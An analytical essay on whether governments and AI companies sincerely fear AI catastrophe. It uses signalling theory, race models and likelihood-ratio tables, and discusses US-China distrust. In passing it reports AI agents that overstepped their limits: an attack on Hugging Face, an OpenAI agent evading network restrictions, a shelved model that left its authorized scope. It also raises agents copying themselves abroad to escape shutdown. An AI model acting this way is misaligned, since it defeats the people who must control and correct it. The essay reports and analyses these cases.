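On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and Fable 5, its public version. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). Anthropic said that officials gave it no specific details of their concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026).

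Of the government's acts, this one is the hardest to explain as a pure search for advantage. It took two of America's best models off the market, and investors warned that it gave Chinese rivals time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*. Officials also seem to have had a real security worry. They had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, Chow (2026) writes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the security warning came from Amazon and other companies.

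But the order left Americans free to use both models, so officials seem to have feared foreign hackers. If they had feared that the models would escape human control, the user's nationality would have made no difference.

The government may also have had a grudge against Anthropic. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, links the restrictions to an earlier dispute in which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. If some officials were happy to hurt Anthropic, they would have seen its losses as a benefit. The department lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the review would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

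### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which, after the Hugging Face attack, amounts to admitting that the problem is real.

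The accord does not require its signatories to slow down. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or single method of testing. The January rule on H200 exports is stricter because it requires an independent laboratory with no financial interest in the deal to test chips from each shipment before they leave for China.

B can't tell from the signatures which signers are alarmed. Amodei, who had called for slower development, signed, but so did Trump, who opposes a slowdown, and Nvidia, which sells more chips the faster everyone builds. Signalling theory calls this pooling, because signers with different motives sent the same signal.

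Signing may even have benefited the large companies, because they could end up writing rules for their smaller competitors. Under the accord, the signatories will meet to set standards, and judging by the text, some of its steps might later become law. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy about being left out while Washington met the major ones.

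### What the companies gave up

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that cared only about winning would have done this, but so might an alarmed one that had concluded that pausing while others continued was useless. Either way, the promise was a poor example of tied hands, because Anthropic could withdraw it when competition increased.

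The pauses of August and September cost more. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September another OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions, and the company announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

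These are real sacrifices, since a few weeks matter when rivals are months apart. But a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has ordinary reasons to stop and fix the problem. It could face lawsuits, and few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. B can conclude that OpenAI thinks its current controls are inadequate, but not that OpenAI fears a catastrophe. And a company that shelves a release can still use the model for its own research, so the delay may slow the race very little.

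Evaluators embedded in the companies could tell B more, because a company that exaggerated or hid the danger would risk exposure by letting them in. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has promised to match Anthropic's commitment. How much B can learn from the evaluators depends on whether they may publish findings that the company dislikes.

OpenAI's lobbying points the other way. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A mandatory audit would bind OpenAI's rivals too, which is what a frightened company in a race should want. (A company could also oppose a clumsy state bill and still want a good national one. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents in public.)

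### Researchers who quit

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his Anthropic equity had vested. Daniel Kokotajlo had taken a similar risk in 2024, when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. He expected the refusal to cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to The New York Times. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the equity, but he didn't know it would when he refused to sign.

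Both men stood to lose a lot personally and had no obvious way to gain much. Of all the acts considered here, theirs come closest to meeting the separating condition, so B should be fairly sure that they meant what they said.

The resignations are weaker evidence that the employees were right than that they were sincere. Suppose the leading companies employ 10,000 people, and that even in a safe world one employee in 2,000 would become alarmed enough to quit each year. B should then expect about five such resignations a year, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. A single resignation is therefore almost no evidence of danger. The number of resignations, and what the people leaving had seen, would be much more informative.

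### Rough likelihood ratios

The table gives illustrative guesses of how likely each act would be if the actor sincerely feared an AI catastrophe, and how likely if it only wanted an advantage. A reader in Beijing would change some of the numbers.

| Act | Who paid | Who gained | If alarmed | If seeking advantage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, including the November 2026 rule | Chipmakers, Chinese developers | American developers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
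| Permission to sell H200 chips | Washington, in lost lead | Nvidia, Chinese buyers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic, its customers | Rival developers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| White House accord | Signatories, slightly | Signatories | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's withdrawn pledge | Those who relied on it | Anthropic | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Training pauses | OpenAI, Anthropic | Their rivals | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
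| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Its rivals | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI, Anthropic | The same, if reports are good | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Lobbying against mandatory audits | Supporters of the audits | OpenAI | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Resigning at the cost of equity | The researcher | Almost nobody | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 |

If B starts with an even chance that each actor is alarmed and multiplies the ratios, its estimates are 43% for Washington, 65% for Anthropic and 71% for OpenAI. Multiplying overstates the evidence that the companies are alarmed, because the pauses, the shelved model and the evaluators all followed the same run of incidents. If B treats them as one response and counts only the evaluators, its estimate falls to 56% for Anthropic and 50% for OpenAI.

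Even the generous figures would barely change B's view of the danger. In the earlier example, a warning raised B's estimate from 5% to 8%, or to 12% if the sender proved it wasn't scheming. Evidence as strong as the companies' acts would raise it to between 9% and 10%.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Many people think B can judge the companies' sincerity without weighing these restrictions, because the companies are still building AI. Evan Hubinger, for example, still works at Anthropic, although he puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. They argue that a man who thought his factory might well kill his family would close it, even if the factory across the road was dangerous too.

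The objection treats stopping as a decision that A makes alone, about a risk that A controls. In the standard picture of an AI race, neither is true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out that picture in order to attack it. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing pays more whatever the other side does, so both race, although both would have preferred to hold back together. A sincere player and a cynical one make the same move. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs understate the dangers of racing. They allow that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but doubt that any opponent is, partly because one side's restraint can influence the other's.)

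*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a KU Leuven preprint on leaders and laggards, calculates how much a state must fear a catastrophe before it stops racing. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that pauses to work on safety is less likely to win, but avoids that risk if it does. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

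A state should pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−k)) × (1 − P) − 1

and should pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^k − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), P is the state's chance of winning if both sides behave alike, and W is how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 to 1. The speed advantage from racing, k, is (1 − s) divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. The table sets uncertainty at 0.2 and W at 1, which means the winner takes everything.

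| The state's chance of winning (P) | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 73% (leader) | At any C | C of 0.70 or more |
| 50% (level) | C of 0.76 or more | C of 2.16 or more |
| 27% (laggard) | C of 1.57 or more | C of 3.63 or more |

A state might be level with its rival and think a catastrophe would be one and a half times as bad as a safe win would be good. It would race for as long as its rival raced and stop if its rival stopped. While both were racing, the rival would see no sign of the state's fear, even though that fear was real.

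The fear of losing also affects whether a state stops. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". This view is close to setting W at 1. If W were 0.7, the level state would stop alone at a C of 1.22 instead of 2.16. An official who races may therefore fear AI as much as one who wouldn't, but fear China more.

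But the same numbers also support the objection in two ways. A leader with a 73% chance of winning should stop at a C of only 0.70, even if its rivals don't, so "our rivals won't stop" becomes a weaker excuse as A's lead grows. And people who warn of extinction surely think it more than 2.16 times as bad as winning is good, so by this model they should stop even when the race is level.

Defending them requires questioning how the model treats a pause. In the model, a level state that pauses alone still has a 32% chance of finishing first. A company that really stopped would have no chance, and its rival would win with the same 15% risk of catastrophe, so stopping would achieve nothing, however large C was.

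Dropping out could even do harm if A is the more careful of the two. Suppose A's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 20% chance. If each is equally likely to win the race, the overall risk is 15%, and if A drops out, it rises to 20%. Hubinger seems to reason this way. He supported Coxon's statement and conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, but he stayed because he believes the company is trying its best.

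Coxon presumably thinks that the race makes everyone careless. If A's departure let the rival slow down and cut its own risk to 8%, the overall risk would fall from 15% to 8%, and A should leave. The two colleagues have much the same fear, but one left and the other stayed. Which of them is right depends on how rivals would react, and no one, including B, has good evidence on that.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which even firms that care only about profit sometimes hold back. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and whenever the more advanced of two firms gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, their only stable choice is to pace themselves. In between, either outcome is stable, so two equally worried pairs of firms could behave in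 opposite ways because of what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose full-speed development by both firms would raise each one's profits by 10% a year, and safety research moves half as fast. If the risk is the same however far development gets ahead of safety, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing once the risk exceeds 5% a year. When both keep pace, a firm with a lead still gets some distance ahead of safety, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. So a temporary pause like OpenAI's can be purely selfish and still show that the company believes in the risk.

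People have gone ahead with projects that frightened them. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but Stafford and colleagues report that physicists remained worried until the first test in July 1945, and attribute the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so this fear explains the programme better than it explains the test. People may continue a race after their original reason for it has gone.

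B should therefore become only slightly less confident that A is sincere when A fails to stop. If a sincerely alarmed A would keep going 80% of the time and a schemer always would, the likelihood ratio is 0.8, and a 50% probability that A is sincere falls to 44%. A critic who also starts at 50% but thinks that nine in ten alarmed companies would stop should lower that probability to 9%.

### Whether they asked for a mutual limit

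A sincere actor trapped in a race would accept a mutual pause, so it should be proposing one, with enough inspection to make the pause hold. Suppose an alarmed A would make such an offer 70% of the time and a schemer, who has more to fear from inspectors, 20% of the time. The absence of an offer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.8, or about 0.4, and lowers the probability that A is sincere from 50% to 27%. This is much stronger evidence against sincerity than A's failure to stop.

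Several people at the companies partly pass this test. Axios reports that executives and researchers are urging governments and rivals to impose restraint across the field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". In their letter, employees ask for the tools that a mutual limit would need. Amodei wants coordination with China eventually, but wants tighter chip controls first.

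Washington's actions show less sign of sincere alarm. Bessent took it for granted that China would refuse to pause, whereas an alarmed government would have tested that assumption with an offer. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He may have meant it, but nobody can check compliance with an undefined limit.

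An offer to pause isn't conclusive evidence of alarm either. In the table above, a state with a 73% chance of winning would join a mutual pause at any C, even if it thought a catastrophe was no worse than losing the prize. A laggard would join only if C were at least 1.57. B therefore learns little about how frightened the leader is when the leader proposes a pause. Washington would learn a good deal more from the same proposal by China, the laggard.

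### Restrictions that would separate the types

A leading state that wanted its warnings to be believed could propose a limit that would take away its lead. A mutual halt would preserve that lead, but a common ceiling on capability would not, because the leading state would reach the ceiling first and have to wait while its rival caught up.

In the earlier example, being believed was worth 20 to an alarmed sender and 5 to a schemer, and 5 of each value came from preserving the lead. A common ceiling removes the lead, so the values fall to 15 and 0. A schemer would then give up nothing for such a deal, while an alarmed sender would still give up a lot. The ceiling would have to be below the level at which systems become dangerous, or an alarmed A could reasonably object that it was helping a second country reach that level.

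A should also lose customers by making the sacrifice. If American companies withdrew their most capable agents from sale until the agents passed an agreed test, some of their business would go to Chinese developers, making the side-gain negative. OpenAI took a small step of this kind when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The step would have revealed more if OpenAI had also stopped using the model internally and let outsiders confirm that it had.

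Internal use matters because B can't see it. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, since a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A limit on releases alone would leave a schemer free to race in private. Inspectors would need access to the models a company trains and uses internally as well as the ones it sells.

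A should also keep its sacrifice separate from measures that hold B back. In the earlier example, a year-long halt stopped being informative once its side-gain reached 5. Tighter chip controls could provide that much if a company can get them only by accepting the halt. If the company could get the controls without the halt, they wouldn't make the halt any easier for a schemer to accept. But Beijing would have to know that the controls were available separately, and the two cases look the same from a distance.

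## Whether governments update their beliefs the way the models assume

The calculations so far describe how B should revise its beliefs, but real officials may not revise theirs that way. They may dismiss a signal because it doesn't fit what they already think of the sender, or they may be watching for something else. In either case, Beijing could keep its existing beliefs even after the United States made a sacrifice that no schemer would make.

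### Images of the adversary

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis made the classic case for doubting that governments update their beliefs as the models assume. He argued from psychology and diplomatic history that decision-makers hold an image of each rival and fit new information into it. Someone who thinks a rival is hostile will see a friendly gesture as a trick or a sign of weakness. Ole Holsti's study of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, provides a well-known example. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

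Jervis thought this habit was partly reasonable, since scientists also keep a well-supported theory when a single experiment contradicts it. He objected that people often count an event as confirming their image of a rival when other images predict it just as well. An official who takes each new chip rule as proof of American scheming makes this mistake, because the United States might well impose the same rule if it were afraid of AI.

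He also observed that people see other governments as more unified and calculating than they really are. A Chinese official who did this might see Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department's rules and Trump's talk of winning as parts of one plan, even though the Americans behind them disagree in public.

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo examined which signals officials notice. She used about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study British assessments of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, such as their impressions from meeting a foreign leader, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's military forces, which they had long experience measuring. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did a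 lot to change his view of Soviet intentions, while his intelligence agencies kept studying Soviet weapons.

If Chinese officials behave similarly, Xi's opinion of American sincerity may depend more on his conversations with Trump than on anything OpenAI has paused. Chinese intelligence would presumably count American chips and data centres. A halted training run is neither vivid nor easy to count, so both Xi and his intelligence services might overlook it. But the officials Yarhi-Milo studied were British and American, and they were judging whether a rival was aggressive. Archives also can't show what the same officials would have believed without a particular signal, though experiments can come closer.

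### Experiments on how people read signals

The most direct evidence about politicians comes from Israel. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), presented a hypothetical dispute to about 90 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Politicians and the public both judged a foreign state more resolved when it used either kind of costly signal that Fearon described, tying hands or sinking costs. But the politicians varied a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained this variation better than their military or political experience did.

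So experienced politicians respond to costly signals roughly as the models assume. But like the participants in Quek's test of the four mechanisms, they were judging a state's resolve, not whether a claim about the world was true. The sample is also small for comparing types of politicians.

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used two survey experiments to study how the American public interpreted costly signals of reassurance in the setting of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who updated most were those who needed the least reassurance, so the signals pushed opinions further apart. They attribute this to motivated skepticism, the tendency to look harder for flaws in unwelcome information. The participants were ordinary citizens, so the study doesn't show that officials with access to intelligence would react the same way.

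Another experiment on Americans found that hostile signals are easier to send than friendly ones. In *Quick on the Draw* (2022), participants saw the mobilization of a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but didn't see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Chinese officials share this bias, one new chip rule could outweigh several weeks of paused training.

Senders may not realize how little their signals convey. Quek ran three controlled experiments for *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016). Senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as theory predicts, but receivers didn't back down as the senders expected. An AI company that pauses its training could likewise overestimate how much the pause conveys to its rival, because only the company feels the loss.

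Governments may have little experience interpreting costly signals that bring the sender no other benefit. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024), Quek and Dan Altman reviewed the examples of sunk costs in the international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that states prefer to spend the money on something that would also help them in a war. A suspicious B therefore has good reason to look for ways A might benefit from anything it gives up.

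### Evidence from China and the United States

For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. A security dilemma arises when each side arms itself out of fear and the other takes this for aggression. The surveys found signs of such thinking in both publics, especially among the Chinese.

Taking the other country's perspective changed which policies people in the study preferred, and often made them favour escalation. According to the University of Hong Kong summary of the study, the exercise can backfire when people feel a threat to their identity or goals. A Chinese official who tries to think like an American may conclude that America really does want to stay ahead no matter what. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for American policymakers and security officials, Abbe (2026) also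 cautions against relying on empathy to correct misperceptions.

Other remedies have done little better. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that ought to make a rival less frightening:

- the difference between offensive and defensive weapons;
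- economic ties;
- nuclear weapons;
- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's.

None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

All of this evidence comes from the general public. It may still apply to officials, since Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments on elites and ordinary citizens for *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences. But officials rarely decide alone, and committees may be even harder to persuade. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), he and three colleagues found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed those estimates less when they received new information.

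A rising power may be even harder to reassure. According to *The Damocles Delusion*, Russian elites who see their country as more powerful tend to feel more threatened, and American foreign policy documents from the Cold War show a similar pattern. If the same is true in China, the country's growing strength could make American intentions look worse to its leaders.

Suppose a committee updates too slowly, responding to evidence as if the likelihood ratio were only the square root of its true value. A disinterested sender's warning, with a ratio of 9, would then raise a 5% estimate of the danger to 14% instead of 32%. The half-biased rival's warning, with a ratio of 1.7, would raise it to between 6% and 7%, but even a perfect reasoner would only reach 8%. Slow updating therefore matters most when the evidence is strong, and it explains little of why American essays have not persuaded Beijing.

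These experiments concern threats, resolve and hostility, where one side's gain is usually the other's loss. None of them tested a warning about a danger that both countries share.

### How rational receivers can move apart

Bayes' rule would also produce some of the behaviour that psychologists attribute to bias. Suppose one American thinks it 5% likely that Iran is sincere, and another thinks it 40% likely. Both then see a concession and agree that its likelihood ratio is 3. The first moves to 14% and the second to 67%. The gap between them has grown from 35 percentage points to 53, and the person who was more trusting at the start has moved further, although both weighed the evidence identically. The polarization in *The Price of Peace* could partly reflect this arithmetic.

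People who agree on the likelihood ratio will always move in the same direction, so if one becomes more worried and the other less, they must disagree about what the evidence means. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that two Bayesians can move in opposite directions if they hold different beliefs about some further fact that affects the evidence, such as the motives of its source.

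Suppose two Chinese officials both see a 5% chance that advanced AI is dangerous. They agree that an honest A has the same hit rate (90%) and false-alarm rate (10%) as before. They also agree that a dishonest A would warn 80% of the time if AI is safe, because safe AI would be enormously valuable and A would gain most by scaring China away from it. If AI is dangerous, it is worth less, and they expect a dishonest A to warn only 30% of the time. The officials differ only in how likely they think it is that A is honest.

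| Official's belief that A is honest | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Danger after one warning | Danger after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.25 | 15% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 3% | 2% |

After hearing the same warning, one official is three times as worried as before and the other is less worried. A second warning, based on fresh evidence, widens the gap between their levels of worry. Anyone who thinks the chance that A is honest is below about 38% will become less worried after hearing its warnings.

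This distrust is stronger than the kind in the discount formula, under which a warning never counts as evidence of safety. Here, the suspicious official thinks that A lies *because* AI is safe and valuable. Liu Shengyu's post about Anthropic comes fairly close to this view, since he expects AI to be extremely capable and fears that American companies will keep it from others.

One way to tell rational distrust from motivated skepticism is to check whether the receiver applies its doubts evenly. An official who dismisses Amodei's warning because Amodei has something to sell, but accepts Trump's reassurance without asking what Trump wants, is probably choosing the more comfortable conclusion.

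China's response to its own evidence is a better guide to what it believes than its replies to Americans. Suppose a trusted Chinese laboratory finds a danger in a Chinese model, and the finding has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the finding arrives after the first American warning, the trusting official moves from 15% to 63% and the suspicious one from 3% to 25%. Both become much more worried because they can accept the finding without trusting A. An official who rejected the Chinese finding as well would be objecting to the conclusion, whatever its source.

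### China's own warnings and research

Chinese leaders do warn about AI. In July 2026, Xi said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). The state security minister published his essay on AI's six principal risks over a weekend in September, and the foreign ministry replied to Amodei on the Monday. Rao described Beijing as warning that AI threatened China's political, economic and social stability while dismissing American calls to slow down.

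These statements need discounting too. Xi gives up nothing by talking about human control, and it makes China look responsible. A security minister has an interest in finding threats, since they justify his ministry's powers. And an AI that threatens the regime by helping its critics is a very different danger from one that escapes everyone's control, so the minister's alarm is only weak evidence that he accepts Amodei's version.

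Documents written for domestic readers are a little harder to dismiss as diplomacy. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including government policies and company papers, in their original languages. It left out international declarations to capture what each country tells its own people. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need for users to know how AI systems work. The team judged overlap by discussion, without a formal reliability test, and collected the documents in April 2024. The comparison shows that the two countries worry about similar things, but it doesn't show how likely either thinks a catastrophe is.

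More recent evidence comes from Concordia AI, a research group that publishes an annual report on AI safety in China. Thorbecke cites its finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The group also reports that Chinese concern is shifting from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as companies deploy more agents. The same change alarmed Americans after the attack on Hugging Face, although most of the growth in Chinese research came before the attack.

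Researchers write papers for many reasons, including fashion and funding. The figure is also a count, so it could rise just because Chinese AI research is growing overall. It is still useful evidence, because these scientists have no obvious interest in helping Amodei, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese experts regard the whole subject as an American invention.

Chinese companies have done less. Only five of the country's ten leading developers of foundation models (the large models on which other products depend) published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to Concordia. The other five may have run tests without publishing the results. But Beijing supervises its AI companies closely and could order them to publish without having to trust any American.

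### Whether Beijing doubts the danger, the remedy or the motive

A government can reject a call for limits because it doubts the danger, thinks the limits are the wrong remedy, or suspects the motives of whoever is asking. Chinese officials and commentators most often express suspicion about motives. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that talks on AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Thorbecke thinks officials have seen Washington use "national security" to justify export controls and fear that it will use safety the same way.

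The Chinese public is also suspicious. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that only 17% of respondents to a 2025 survey saw the United States as a friend of China. Tsinghua University CISS's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) found that respondents believed the United States was trying to contain China's development but still supported trade between the two countries. This suggests that distrust of American motives doesn't rule out every kind of agreement.

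In his July speech, Xi expressed doubt about the remedy when he objected to "placing one country's security over that of others". That objection would cover any deal that froze an American lead. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, accepts that there is a danger. She lists AI-assisted cyberattacks, the spread of dangerous biological knowledge, and the possibility that one country will mistake another's malfunctioning system for an attack. She calls the lack of trust the core constraint, because each side interprets even the other's precautions as strategic moves. She proposes modest remedies, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises that simulate an AI failure. However, her list of dangers leaves out the one that most worries Amodei, an AI that people can't stop.

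The skepticism about rogue AI seems to go deeper. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. It adds that warnings of doom feel remote and Western to many people in China. This is a real doubt about the danger, and it has some basis, since the Chinese state has more practice at shutting down networks than most governments. Shutdowns would help much less against agents that had already copied themselves to computers abroad.

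A Global Times commentary from late November expresses both attitudes. It responds to an American opinion piece predicting that China will soon panic about AI as well. The commentary denies that any "freak-out" is coming and says that China is already making AI "secure and controllable". It dwells instead on the risk that hawks in Washington will use the debate to push for tighter chip controls, and concludes that China should work harder on its own chips and AI. But a state newspaper writing in English for foreign readers is unlikely to admit fear, so its confidence is weak evidence of what officials think in private.

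China has accepted some positions that Washington supports when they didn't protect an American lead. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that it signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in 2023, acknowledging that misuse or loss of control of AI could cause catastrophic harm. It also agreed with the Biden administration that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. Neither agreement required China to give up much, however, and it didn't join the intergovernmental statement at the next summit, in Seoul.

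Who proposes a limit can matter as much as its terms. Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), by Kertzer and three colleagues, found that groups are as prone to it as individuals. Chinese leaders also have to consider their public. In 2015 Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested ways for a Chinese leader to justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Accepting United Nations mediation raised approval of the leader, while backing down under American military threats lowered it. A Chinese leader who privately agreed with Amodei might still lose public approval by accepting a limit that arrived alongside chip controls.

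It is harder to tell what Beijing believes about the danger itself. The table gives each of three possible beliefs a one-in-three chance, then uses guessed likelihoods to update those chances after two observations.

| What Beijing might believe | Would warn about AI but refuse to slow down | Would let half its leading developers publish no safety results | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
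| AI isn't very dangerous | 0.2 | 0.9 | 19% |
| AI is dangerous, but the Chinese state can control it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 52% |
| AI could escape even the state's control | 0.7 | 0.4 | 29% |

The first observation counts against the idea that Beijing thinks AI is harmless, but a confident government and a frightened one would both behave that way if they distrusted American limits. The second is a better test of whether Beijing is afraid, because what China asks of its own companies doesn't depend on American motives. It suggests that Beijing is confident rather than afraid, but not strongly enough to be sure. Different parts of the Chinese government may also hold different beliefs.

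Distrust of the proposed limits is the more immediate obstacle, since it would lead Beijing to reject Amodei's terms whichever of the three it believed. But even if Washington dropped the chip controls and offered a pause that gave America no advantage, a government that believed it could always shut its AI systems down would see little reason to slow development. It would probably agree to joint testing and incident reports and keep building more capable systems. Chinese laboratories could check that belief by running a sealed test of their own agents and trying to shut them all down at the end.

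## How far belief must move before a skeptical state should act

A government can take precautions against a danger it thinks unlikely, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. B can therefore act before settling whether AI is dangerous, as long as it thinks the danger is likely enough to make a particular precaution worth its drawbacks.

### The action threshold

Let p be B's probability that the danger hypothesis is true. Let L be the loss B should expect if the hypothesis is true and nobody takes precautions, which is the harm a catastrophe would do multiplied by the chance that one happens. A precaution costs C and removes a share r of that loss. On average it saves B p × r × L, so B should take it when

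p > C / (rL)

The table applies this to three precautions, using invented costs and an L of 100.

| Precaution | Cost (C) | Share of the risk removed (r) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | 0.03 | 2% | 1.5% |
| Testing its own models regularly | 0.6 | 10% | 6% |
| Accepting a mutual cap on development | 20 | 50% | 40% |

Incident reports do little to prevent a catastrophe, but the only harm to B is some embarrassment and a few revealed weaknesses. Regular testing takes staff and computers and delays some releases. B can test without A's agreement, and its companies would get more reliable products even if the danger proved imaginary, so the true threshold for testing may be well below 6%. A cap on development makes B give up economic growth and perhaps military strength, so B needs to be far more confident of the danger before accepting one. A state that puts the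 danger at 10% should test its models and refuse the cap, so refusing the cap doesn't show that a state disbelieves in the danger.

The terms of a cap affect how far a skeptical state's belief must move before it should accept it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a limit on the computing power used to train a model. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organization would work out when countries can safely relax the limit. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

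Suppose the cap in the table costs B 4 a year for five years. If B were sure to find out within a year that AI was safe, and could then leave, a false alarm would cost it 4 instead of 20. B's threshold for accepting the cap would then fall from 40% to about 12%. With only an even chance of finding out in time, the threshold would be 29%. But A could also leave easily, which reduces the share of the risk that B can expect the cap to remove.

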